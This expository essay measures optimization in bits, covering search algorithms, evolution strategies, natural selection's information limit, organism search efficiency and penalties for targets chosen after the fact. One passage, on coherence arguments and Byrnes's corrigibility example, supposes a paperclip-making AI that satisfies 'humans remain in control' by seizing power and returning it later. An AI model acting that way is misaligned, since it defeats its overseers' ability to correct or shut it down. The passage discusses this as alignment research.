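One draw scores 1.44 bits on average, the best of ten scores 4.23, the best of a thousand scores 10.8 and the best of a million scores 20.8. For large n the formula is close to log₂ n + 0.83, so random search gains about one bit each time the number of tries doubles. The nth try adds 1.44/n bits on average, so the thousandth adds about 0.0014 bits. Ties lower these figures, as they did for Altair's three coins.

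If a system gains a steady number of bits per try, its lead over random search grows exponentially. The local search needs about 59 tries on average to get from ten heads to twenty. Random search scores less than 7 bits in 59 tries and needs about a million to reach all heads. The ratio of a million to 59 corresponds to 14 bits, which measures how much better the local search is than random search at this task. Unlike the average rate, this comparison already accounts for early bits being easier to gain.

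### Progress rates in evolution strategies

For decades, researchers have measured how much evolution strategies improve at each step. An *evolution strategy* improves a list of numbers by adding random changes and keeping the better results. *Average Convergence Rate of Evolutionary Algorithms II* (2018) describes two measures from Beyer's theory of these algorithms. The *progress rate* is the expected change in the distance to the best solution in one generation, and the *quality gain* is the expected change in fitness. *Quality Gain Analysis of the Weighted Recombination Evolution Strategy* (2016) instead defines quality gain as the expected relative decrease in the function being minimized.

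The standard test is the sphere function, the squared distance to the optimum. In the simplest strategy, one parent has one offspring per generation and the better of the two survives. Tiny mutations succeed almost half the time but gain little, and large ones rarely succeed. *The Quantum Sphere* (2026) uses the known limits for a large number of dimensions r as reference values. If σ* is the mutation size multiplied by r and divided by the distance, the progress rate as a share of the distance, multiplied by r, is

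ψ* = σ* φ(σ*/2) − (σ*²/2)(1 − Φ(σ*/2)),

where φ and Φ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The best value is 0.2025, at σ* = 1.224, where 27 percent of mutations succeed. A common rule of thumb adjusts the mutation size until one in five succeeds, which gives 0.1879, or 93 percent of the best rate.

These numbers can be converted into bits. If the baseline is a random point in a ball of radius R around the optimum, the share of the ball within distance ρ of the centre is (ρ/R)ʳ, so a point at that distance scores r log₂(R/ρ) bits. Each generation lowers the natural logarithm of ρ by ψ*/r on average. The r cancels, so the normalized progress rate ψ* is the average score gained per generation, in nats. Its maximum is 0.29 bits per generation when the number of dimensions is large. In 100 dimensions, a thousand well-tuned generations add about 292 bits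 and bring the point to less than a seventh of its starting distance. The best of a thousand random draws typically scores about 10.8 bits and is only about 7 percent closer to the centre than the edge of the ball is.

The rate stays constant because the sphere looks the same at every distance, as long as the mutations shrink with the distance. According to *Mutation Strength Adaptation of the (μ/μI, λ)-ES for Large Population Sizes* (2024), which studies strategies with many parents and offspring, standard methods of adjusting the mutation size settle into such a constant rate of expected progress. Expected progress is positive only if the normalized mutation size is below a certain limit.

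On other functions the two measures can give different results. For example, the function x² + y²/10,000 forms a long, narrow valley. Moving from the point x = 1, y = 100 to x = 0, y = 100 halves the function value, a large quality gain, but shortens the distance to the optimum by only 0.005 percent. One measure ranks points by function value and the other by distance to the optimum, and the algorithm can observe only the function value.

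*Average Convergence Rate of Evolutionary Algorithms II* also notes that Auger and Hansen argued that the progress rate has limits as a predictor. For example, suppose each step either halves the distance or multiplies it by 1.6, with equal probability. The average distance grows by 5 percent per step, so the progress rate indicates that the system is getting worse. But a halving and an increase together multiply the distance by 0.8, so after 100 steps it has typically shrunk by a factor of about 70,000. The average is large only because of a few very unlucky runs. A score in bits averages the logarithm of the distance, which better predicts how a single run will go.

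### Fixed targets and fixed budgets

People who compare algorithms often plot the quality of the best solution so far against the number of evaluations (candidate solutions tested) instead of using rates. They then compare either the quality reached within a fixed budget, which is a vertical cut through the plot, or the time taken to reach a fixed target quality, which is a horizontal cut. The time to reach a target is called a hitting time.

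*COCO* (2016), which describes how the benchmarking platform of that name assesses performance, prefers fixed targets because the results are quantitative and easy to interpret. It is clear what reaching a target in half the time means, but doubling a quality value may have no clear meaning. Fixed targets also suit algorithms that use only the ranking of solutions. Cubing the number of heads doesn't change how such an algorithm behaves, so it takes the same time to reach 3,375 on the new scale as to reach 15 heads on the old one. The difference in average quality after 50 tries does change. Scoring quality in bits makes fixed-budget results invariant too, since bits depend only on the ordering and the baseline, but the choice of baseline is disputed.

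Measuring at a fixed budget always gives a result, as *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020) points out, because any real computation has a limited budget. With a fixed target, a run may never reach it. *COCO* (2016), the general description of the platform, treats the runtime of such a run as undefined, but at least as long as the run lasted. Leaving out the failed runs would make an algorithm that either succeeds quickly or not at all look better than it is.

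A single target can also hide most of the curve. *Fixed-Target Runtime Analysis* (2020) criticizes the usual practice in the theory of evolutionary algorithms of reporting only the time needed to find an optimal solution, which doesn't show how good the solutions are along the way. A proof about the optimum often yields results for intermediate targets with little extra work. In the local search with coins, the 59 tries are the sum of the average waits for each head. Stopping the sum early gives an average of 13 tries to reach 15 heads and 39 to reach 19, so the last head takes a third of the total time.

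Often nobody knows the time budget in advance. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026) lists several kinds of partial knowledge, such as knowing that the budget is between one and two hours, that it is probably 90 minutes but might be cut short, or that good solutions in the first minute are preferred. In such cases, researchers can estimate the probability that an algorithm attains quality z by time t, for every z and t. This is the time-bounded reachability described in the section on deadlines, computed for every target region at once. The paper warns against reducing the whole curve to a single number, as one popular measure based on the area beside the curve does.

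### The speed limit on natural selection

Selection can add only a limited amount of information to a population per generation. Hledík (2024) derives this limit in *Genetic information and biological optimization*, from work with Nick Barton and Gašper Tkačik. A population's state is the list of its genotype frequencies. Chance makes this state unpredictable, so it has a probability distribution, which depends on whether selection acts. The accumulated information is the KL divergence of the distribution with selection from the distribution without it.

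The proof applies the chain rule to the path law of the population, reading it in both directions. Read forward, the divergence between the histories with and without selection is the initial information plus the divergence that selection adds in each generation. Read backward, it is the final information plus a remainder that cannot be negative, which reflects selection's influence on how the population got there. So the gain in information is at most the sum of the divergences that selection adds. For standard models of reproduction, this becomes

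bits gained per generation ≤ k × N × C,

where N is the population size and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection acts on both parents. C is the cost of selection, the KL divergence between a parent drawn with selection and a parent drawn without it. If only half of the population breeds, C is 1 bit.

Earlier limits by Kimura and by Worden were far stricter, allowing one bit per unit of cost where Hledík's bound allows up to N. How close the gain comes to Hledík's bound depends on the strength of selection. Suppose one individual in an asexual population of 100 carries a new mutation. Without selection, the mutation eventually takes over with probability 0.01. If only the carrier may breed, the takeover is certain, which adds log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. C is also 6.64, so the gain is one bit per unit of cost, and the bound of 664 bits is very loose. Selection this strong determines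 the parent of all 100 offspring, and most of it only makes the takeover faster. Very weak selection shifts the odds only slightly but can gain nearly 100 bits per unit of cost.

Hledík illustrates the bound with a population of 10,000, k = 2 and a cost of 0.03. This gives a limit of 600 bits per generation, so a million generations could accumulate up to 6 × 10⁸ bits, a tenth of the maximum capacity of the human genome. He thinks this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains. Since the figure is an upper limit, we can infer little from it about how fast humans actually evolved.

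The example also shows how much the unit of time matters. A limit of 600 bits per generation is 0.06 bits per individual, which is less than the 0.29 bits per offspring of the simple evolution strategy, though the two have different baselines. A large population gains speed by testing many individuals in parallel. Whether to divide by generations or by individuals depends on whether time or individuals are in short supply.

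### Search efficiency in organisms

Robert Chis-Ciure and Michael Levin compare times directly. In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, they define the search efficiency of an organism as

K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent),

where τ_agent is the expected cost for the organism to reach its goal and τ_blind is the expected cost for a random walk in the same space under the same physical constraints. The cost can be in energy or time. One unit of K is a factor of ten, or 3.32 bits, and K adds up over independent stages. In these terms, the local search with coins has a K of 4.3 against random drawing. The lever from the earlier sections cuts the average wait for entering IN from 100 steps to 20, for a K of 0.70, or 2.32 bits. The latch has a K of 0, because K measures arrival and ignores what happens afterwards.

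Their first organism is an amoeba that follows a chemical gradient to food 100 micrometres away, about ten times its own length. Measurements of how amoebas wander without a gradient suggest that a random walk, the baseline, would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. A real amoeba takes about 100 seconds, so K is 2.18 to 2.30, or 7.2 to 7.6 bits. Chis-Ciure and Levin note that another common formula for the random walk halves its time and lowers K to between 1.88 and 2.00. The uncertainty in K is small compared with its value.

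The second example is the planarian, a flatworm that can regrow its head. Barium chloride destroys the head, but the worm grows a new one that tolerates the chemical within 37 days. About 2,700 genes change their activity in the process. Chis-Ciure and Levin assume that tolerance requires a change in a particular ten of them, which leaves about 5.6 × 10²⁷ combinations to test. If 100,000 stem cells each tested a new combination every 30 hours, covering them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worm takes 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so K is about 21, or 70 bits. (At one point they describe the saving as ten-billion-fold, but their own figures give 10²¹.)

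Chis-Ciure and Levin call this estimate a conservative minimum, but other assumptions could lower it. If a million different combinations worked equally well, K would fall from 21 to 15. K would also fall if genes responded in groups, because there would be far fewer combinations to test. Choosing the ten genes from all 138,026 coding sequences in the data would instead raise K to about 38. Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is only as good as its null model, and value it for forcing people to state that model openly. This is useful, but an estimate that can change by 17 orders of magnitude cannot support a common scale for worms and amoebas.

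The comparison also counts whatever the worm inherited from its ancestors as progress made in its 37 days. Yudkowsky's *Optimization* suggests measuring how much earlier optimization a system needed to achieve its result, rather than dividing by resources. A worm that inherited a general response to damaged ion channels would have very little left to search for.

### Getting worse first

A system may accept early losses to gain more later. For example, two machines each start with 20 coins, ten of them heads up. The steady machine turns over one tail per step. The investing machine spends three steps building a better arm, losing one head per step, then turns over three tails per step until none are left.

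| Clock stops at step | Heads, steady | Heads, investing | Average rate, steady | Average rate, investing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 7 | 0.72 bits | −0.23 bits |
| 5 | 15 | 13 | 0.97 bits | 0.43 bits |
| 6 | 16 | 16 | 1.11 bits | 1.11 bits |
| 8 | 18 | 20 | 1.44 bits | 2.40 bits |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 1.92 bits | 1.92 bits |

The investing machine's momentary rate is negative for three steps, while it is doing what will make it faster. Its average rate is lower than, equal to or higher than the steady machine's, depending on when measurement stops. Comparing how soon the machines reach a fixed target has a similar problem, because the result depends on the target: the steady machine reaches 13 heads first, and the investing machine reaches 20 first. The dip is small in bits, since falling from ten heads to seven loses only 0.68 bits, while falling from 19 to 16 would lose 8.2.

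Choosing each move for its immediate gain can be a mistake even without deliberate investment. *Maximizing Drift is Not Optimal for Solving OneMax* (2019) shows that an algorithm that maximizes its expected progress at every step does not have the shortest expected total time. Expected progress counts every new 1 in the string equally, although the last ones take much longer to find. RLS_opt, the version with the shortest expected total time, does not have the best expected quality at smaller budgets. In 500 simulated runs on strings of 1,000 bits, it averaged 10 percent more 1s than ordinary local search after 100 evaluations, but 1 percent more after 2,500.

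Animal and plant breeders face a similar choice. Hledík cites work showing that very strong selection can increase the immediate gain but reduce the long-term gain, because it uses up genetic diversity. A breeder who keeps only the best two animals gets the best next generation but leaves little variation for improving later ones.

The momentary rate is the right measure when a state's score determines how much it can still improve, as on the sphere function, where only the distance to the optimum matters. It also helps in deciding when to stop, because a search is worth continuing only while the likely improvement from the next try justifies the resources it uses. If the end time is fixed, the score at that time is enough, and dividing it by the duration doesn't change the ranking because the duration is the same for every system. If a certain quality is required, the time to reach it is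 the better measure.

When the stopping time is unknown, one has to weight the possible times. Suppose the clock is equally likely to stop after any of steps 1 to 10. The investing machine then averages more bits than the steady one (8.7 versus 8.1) but fewer heads (14.2 versus 15.5). Which machine is better depends on how much more the last few heads are worth than the first, which the ordering alone doesn't determine.

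An investment can get credit when it is made only if one specifies how the system will behave later. The section on whole histories credits each step with the change in the probability of eventual success, and that probability depends on what happens afterward. Under the untouched baseline, building an arm earns nothing, because the baseline never uses it. Under the best possible policy, the probability of success already assumes that someone will build the arm when it is useful, so good moves earn nothing on average and mistakes lose credit. An observer who knows how the system will behave can predict the result without using rates.

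Some changes that help a system later don't show up in its average rate of improvement. Suppose the IN/OUT system is IN, and its controller takes it OUT for five steps to fit the latch. The system loses 3.32 bits when it leaves and regains them when it returns. Its average rate over the episode is 0, the same as if it had never left, although its later stays IN will last about nine times as long. The same happens when a power station shuts down for repairs and then restarts. The benefit of the repairs is visible only when the escape rates before and after them are compared.

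## Targets chosen after the fact

Suppose each day has an independent 50% chance of rain. At the end of June, someone lists which days were wet and which were dry, and declares that list the target. The probability of getting exactly that list was 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion, so June scores 30 bits. September will also score 30 bits by this method, and recording mornings and afternoons separately would give a higher score for the same weather. Nobody steered the weather, and the score reflects only how much of it the observer wrote down.

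The main objection to scoring histories is that the target can be chosen after the fact. This resembles the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, in which a man fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. Altair faces the same problem with final states in *Draft: Detecting optimization* (March 2023). If every ordering of states is legitimate, any trajectory can count as strongly optimizing towards whatever state came last. In a continuous system, each state has probability 0, so the score would be infinite.

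### More histories than states

In the IN/OUT system, the problem is much worse for histories than for final states. An observer who names whichever final state occurred has only two possible targets, while the number of targets for an observer who names the exact history doubles with every step. The table gives the average score each observer would report for an untouched system.

| Steps | Naming the final state | Naming the exact history | Possible histories |
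|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 bits | 0.93 bits | 1,024 |
| 100 | 0.47 bits | 11.3 bits | about 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 0.47 bits | 116 bits | about 10³⁰¹ |

Even the most likely history of 1,000 steps, in which the system never leaves OUT, scores 14.5 bits. Targets can also be sets of histories, and there are about 10³⁰⁸ such sets over ten steps.

The number of histories grows this way because chance enters at every step. In Altair's framework each state has only one successor, so there are no more histories than starting states. The same problem then applies to the starting state. Shen (2009), in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability*, gives the example of a number between 0 and 1 that is doubled at every step, with the whole part dropped. An observer who records at each step whether the number is in the lower or upper half obtains the binary digits of the starting number.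 A thousand of these records look like a thousand coin tosses, and specifying them afterwards amounts to specifying a thousand digits of the starting number.

### Every policy is optimal for something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a related argument about agents in 2018. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome. According to coherence arguments, an agent whose choices do not undermine one another must act as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function. Shah pointed out that this rules out no behavior if the outcomes are whole histories. For any policy, one can define a utility function that gives one point for each step where the action matches the policy's, and none otherwise. The policy collects every point, so it is optimal. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly notes that a utility function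 can rank whatever single history occurred above all others.

A score for policies becomes useless if the target is chosen after the fact. In the ten-step lever example, each of the 1,024 policies is the single best policy under the function made for it, so every policy scores 10 bits against a random choice.

Shah concluded that coherence alone does not show that an agent pursues goals in the ordinary sense. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (AI Impacts), Katja Grace accepts that even a creature that only twitches maximizes some utility function, but argues that coherence still pushes agents towards goals.

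Another reply is to allow only goals about future states. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes illustrates this restriction in *Consequentialism and corrigibility* with an example from Yudkowsky. A restaurant customer pays a cent to swap an onion pizza for a pineapple one, another cent to swap that for mushroom, another to go back to pineapple, and so on. The customer is wasting money if they care only about which pizza they end up with, but if they enjoy making the waiter run to the kitchen, they are buying cheap entertainment. If only goals about the final pizza are allowed, some behaviour counts as a mistake, so the claim that behaviour is optimal has some content.

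Scoring only final states does not stop anyone from choosing the target state afterwards, and it also excludes goals that people have. Byrnes's main example is *corrigible* AI, meaning AI that lets people switch it off or change its goals. He imagines a system that makes paperclips and judges each plan by how well it fits two ideas: "there will be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control". The second cannot be expressed as a ranking of states long after the plan has ended, because a plan could then satisfy it by taking power from the humans and handing it back years later.

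A commenter objected, much as Altair does, that later states contain records of the past. Byrnes grants that, because the laws of physics are reversible, any ranking of histories can be rewritten as a ranking of exact final states. But some goals that are simple to state about histories become hopelessly complex when rewritten this way. A preference for telling the truth now, for example, would become a preference about the positions of atoms in 2050.

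Byrnes wants to keep goals about the future because he thinks a capable AI needs them, and he considers it an open question how an AI would reliably learn an idea such as "remain in control". Another commenter warned that any flaw in that idea could let the system turn the universe into paperclips. This is a serious objection to the design, but not to the narrower point that some legitimate goals concern the path.

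*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* starts with preferences over histories and adds axioms that restrict them to those that rewards at each step can represent. The axioms allow goals about the path but exclude arbitrary ones.

### Rules for naming a target

The most direct safeguard is to fix the target before the run. If someone writes down on 31 May which days in June will be wet and which dry, and every day matches, 30 bits is a fair measure of the surprise. But they could also write down all billion possible lists in May and produce the right one in July. The probability that at least one of m targets comes true is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the rule has to subtract log₂ m bits from the score. A match then scores 27 bits if they wrote eight lists and 0 if they wrote all of them.

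An observer who arrives late can't fix the target beforehand, and requiring this can be too strict. In Shen's example, a thousand coin tosses look random until somebody points out that every third toss alternates between heads and tails. Nobody had named this pattern in advance, but few people would still believe the coin was fair, and a fair coin would produce the pattern with probability 2⁻³³². Shen's explanation is that the pattern is simple enough that someone could have thought of it earlier. All the simple, improbable patterns together are still improbable, so one can treat their union as a single target chosen beforehand.

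A validity test is another safeguard. Chattopadhyay's rare-valid sets, for example, admit only histories that meet a standard such as being grammatical. *An Algorithmic Information Theory Critique of Statistical Arguments for Intelligent Design* (2009) describes a stricter test from William Dembski, who argues that some biological structures had a designer. An improbable event counts as "specified" only if it matches a pattern that can be derived from information independent of the event and recognized in a reasonable number of steps. Two hundred heads in a row pass, while a jumbled sequence of 200 tosses fails. The test guards against choosing a target to fit the outcome, but an event that passes it is evidence only against the baseline that made it improbable. For example, a crater that no one designed can gather space probes into an improbable cluster.

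The observer can also choose the target from one run and score the next. September's weather has a one-in-a-billion chance of matching June's list, so a high score that came from choosing the target after the fact will almost certainly disappear. A system that stayed IN from step 10 to step 110 by chance has one chance in 190,000 of doing so again, while a controller will do it easily. A deterministic system that restarts from the same state will always repeat itself, so the new run has to start from a different state or include disturbances, as in the test that Flint proposes in *The ground of optimization*. Shen notes that a repeated sequence discredits the fair-coin hypothesis even if the sequence has no simple pattern, because the second copy can be described briefly by referring to the first. This method can't be applied to the evolution of life, which no one can rerun, and it is hard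 to apply to a company's rise.

### Charging for the description

When there is only one run and nobody named a target in advance, one can charge each target for the length of its description. Any language for targets will do, including the temporal-logic formulas described earlier, provided that its code is *self-delimiting*: no target's string of zeros and ones is the beginning of another's. Let |φ| be the number of bits in the code for target φ. A long sequence of fair coin flips begins with that code with probability 2^(−|φ|), and it cannot begin with two different codes. The probabilities therefore add up to at most 1:

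Σ 2^(−|φ|) ≤ 1, summed over every target φ.

Define the *net score* of φ as its ordinary score minus its length, −log₂ P₀(φ) − |φ|. For a given k, collect all the targets whose net score is at least k. Each of them satisfies

P₀(φ) ≤ 2^(−|φ|) × 2^(−k).

The collection depends only on the baseline and the code, and not on what the system does. The baseline probability that the history meets at least one target in the collection is at most the sum of the targets' probabilities, so it is at most

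2^(−k) × Σ 2^(−|φ|) ≤ 2^(−k).

The bound holds even if the observer searches for the best target after seeing the whole history. Without an optimizer, the chance of finding a target with a net score of 10 bits or more is at most 1 in 1,024, however long the observer searches.

Suppose that "IN at every step from 10 to 110" has a 20-bit code. The stay scores 17.5 bits, so nothing is left after subtracting the code length. A stay from step 10 to step 1,010 scores 140 bits, and 120 are left if its code is also 20 bits long. A stay that starts at step 10 has to last about 118 steps to score 20 bits.

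The 20 bits are realistic. A standard code for whole numbers, the Elias gamma code, writes a number in binary and puts one zero in front for every digit after the first. It takes 7 bits for 10, 13 for 110 and 19 for 1,010. If everyone has agreed beforehand that the target has the form "IN at every step from a to b", the code only has to contain the two numbers.

| Target | Score | Length of code | Net score |
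|---|---|---|---|
| IN at every step from 10 to 110 | 17.5 bits | 20 bits | −2.5 bits |
| IN at every step from 10 to 1,010 | 140 bits | 26 bits | 114 bits |
| IN at every step from 500,000 to 500,100 | 16.9 bits | 74 bits | −57 bits |

Someone might find the stay in the last row by searching a long record for an impressive one. An untouched system has about an even chance of staying IN for a hundred steps at some point in a million, although 16.9 bits, taken alone, correspond to odds of about one in 120,000. The code for the starting step corrects for the search.

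Naming June's exact list of wet and dry days doesn't help either. The list scores 30 bits, but a code that can name every possible list needs at least 30 bits on average. "No rain all month" also scores 30 bits but might take only 10 to write, which leaves a net score of 20. Over repeated runs, the target's description length is subtracted only once. The controller that succeeds with probability 0.9 at a goal with a baseline of 0.1 gains an average of 2.54 bits of evidence per run, so about eight runs offset a 20-bit description.

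### Shorter descriptions and likelier causes

The net score is also the number of bits that the target saves in recording the history. An ideal code based on the baseline takes −log₂ P₀(h) bits for history h. Alternatively, one can write down φ first and then use a code based on the baseline conditioned on φ. The second record takes

|φ| − log₂(P₀(h)/P₀(φ)) bits,

and the difference between the two is −log₂ P₀(φ) − |φ|. A target earns credit only if it compresses the history. Shen gives an everyday version with gzip, a common program for compressing files. Anyone can toss a coin a million times and try to compress the result, but they will never save as much as 1 percent, because fewer than one sequence in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ allows it. One percent of a million bits is 10,000 bits, as in the bound above.

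Altair's reply to the objection reaches a similar result through Bayes' theorem, which describes how evidence should change the probabilities of hypotheses. A fair coin produces 20 heads with a probability of about one in a million, while a coin that always lands heads is certain to produce them. If one coin in ten thousand is rigged for heads, 20 heads make the rigged coin about 105 times as likely as a fair one. A coin rigged to produce a particular jumbled sequence would likewise be certain to produce it. But if the rigged coins are spread evenly over all million or so sequences, the chance of having that particular coin is a million times smaller, which cancels the evidence in its favor. The odds that the coin is rigged therefore stay at one in ten thousand.

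To generalize the argument, Altair gives each hypothesis a prior weight that halves with every extra bit of its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that expresses it. This weighting can pick up any computable pattern, including ones people would miss, such as the binary digits of pi. If the prior odds that some mechanism guarantees φ are 2^(−|φ|), the odds after the history meets φ are 2 to the power of the net score. For the stay from step 10 to step 1,010, the odds are 2¹¹⁴ to 1 against the untouched system.

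These odds assume a reasonable prior, but real mechanisms may not become half as common with each extra bit of description. The 2^(−k) bound doesn't need this assumption, but it only limits how often the baseline will produce a high net score. It doesn't give the probability that an optimizer exists.

Altair also suggests that final states that look special will have low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that they have a short exact description. Simplicity alone is not enough, because a thousand steps OUT are as easy to describe as a thousand steps IN, but an untouched system is vastly more likely to produce the steps OUT. If a system's baseline is uneven, the length of an outcome's shortest description has to be compared with the length of its code under the baseline.

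He adds that people rarely face the paradox in practice because they bring a goal to the measurement. For an optimizer located in a specific part of the system, he recommends two other tests, which check whether it still does well in other environments and whether its internal structure includes an explicit criterion, sensors, and actuators that respond to them. Both tests require more than a record of one history.

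### What the charge leaves open

The length of a description depends on the language, so the language has to be fixed beforehand. An observer who could invent one after June had ended could give June's weather a one-bit code and report 29 bits. A single language serves for all targets. The shortest descriptions of a target in any two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Shen points out that the choice of language is therefore unimportant for very long sequences, but that, strictly speaking, one cannot say which of two events is simpler. In the IN/OUT example, a language that needs 10 bits instead of 20 to describe the 17.5-bit stay would give it a net score of 7.5.

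No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so an observer usually has only the shortest description found so far. Finding a shorter one can only raise the net score, so the observer's score may be too low but not too high. The underestimate can be very large. Shen describes pseudorandom generators, programs that turn a seed of perhaps 1,000 bits into ten billion bits. If certain widely believed conjectures are true, no fast test can distinguish those bits from coin tosses. If a system followed such a sequence, its history would have an enormous net score that no one could discover without the seed.

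Other targets have no short description. A locksmith who cuts a key to fit a lock with a random pattern has hit a very small target, but describing the pattern takes as many bits as the key scores. Shen's suggestion of *conditional complexity* helps, because it counts only the bits needed beyond the information available beforehand. Someone who has the lock can describe the key as "the one that fits". Altair argues that real optimizers tend to have compressible targets, because a target stored inside an optimizer has to be much smaller than the state of the whole system. But he acknowledges in his introductory draft that evolution has no target written down anywhere.

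A target with a high net score may not be what the agent was aiming at. Suppose an agent keeps a system OUT for a thousand steps by undoing every entry. It could be a competent agent that wants OUT, or one that wants IN and always chooses the worst action. The two explanations are about equally long and predict the same behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that when an agent may be irrational, we cannot separate its goals from its way of pursuing them, even if we prefer simple explanations. We also need some assumption from outside the observations about what the agent is likely to want or how well it plans.

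The 10-bit penalty for choosing the target after the fact also does not correct a bad baseline. In a climate where each day has a 0.9 probability of repeating the previous day's weather, a month without rain scores only 5.4 bits, so nothing is left after the penalty. An observer who assumed independent days would score the same month at 30 bits, report a net score of 20, and could mistake an ordinary dry spell for evidence that someone was controlling the weather.

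### Entropy without a target

Daniel C, who has worked with Aram Ebtekar on algorithmic thermodynamics, uses description length to measure optimization without naming a target. He starts from the entropy of a physical system, which usually depends on a probability distribution and therefore on what an observer believes. His example is Maxwell's demon, which can keep sorting molecules only while its memory has room for what it learns about them. He argues that an observer's beliefs about the memory shouldn't affect how much work the demon can do.

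Algorithmic thermodynamics, which Ebtekar and Marcus Hutter set out in a 2025 paper, instead assigns an entropy to each state. In the simplest case, this entropy is the Kolmogorov complexity of a string encoding the state. Suppose the demon's memory has 1,000 cells and its notes fill 600 of them. If a 100-bit program can reproduce the notes, the demon can store the program instead and free 500 cells. If the notes have no shorter description, it can't free any cells without destroying information. The available space therefore depends on the notes, not on anyone's beliefs about them.

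The laws of physics never merge two exact states into one, so an optimizer can make one part of the world more orderly only if the differences between that part's possible earlier states are preserved elsewhere. Daniel C describes three ways of doing this. A builder's work gives off heat, which carries entropy into the surroundings. Maxwell's demon moves entropy from the gas into its own memory. An agent whose memory already holds a copy of a system's configuration can use that copy to reset the system to a simple state without raising the entropy of anything else. Compression reduces the waste heat released in the first case, the notes stored in the second, and the information needed in advance in the third.

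An observer who learns more about the demon's memory seems to gain power over it. Daniel C explains this as a physical fact about the observer, whose brain now contains information about the memory and could use that information to clear some of the memory's space. An agent's beliefs count towards its capacity to optimize only to the extent that the physical form of those beliefs shares information with the world.

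The definition still depends on a choice of general-purpose computer. Daniel C cites Ebtekar and Hutter's argument that the effect is small for any realistic pair of computers. That is plausible for a gas, whose entropy is an enormous number of bits. But a difference of even a hundred bits between two computers would exceed most of the scores for the IN/OUT system.

Algorithmic entropy also measures how orderly a state is, not whether anyone wanted it. A library sorted by author and one sorted by title can be equally simple to describe. To apply the measure to time, one could encode a whole history as a single string. In the simplest version, which treats all strings of the same length alike, a thousand steps IN and a thousand steps OUT would be about equally orderly, although the escape rate of IN is more than nine times that of OUT.
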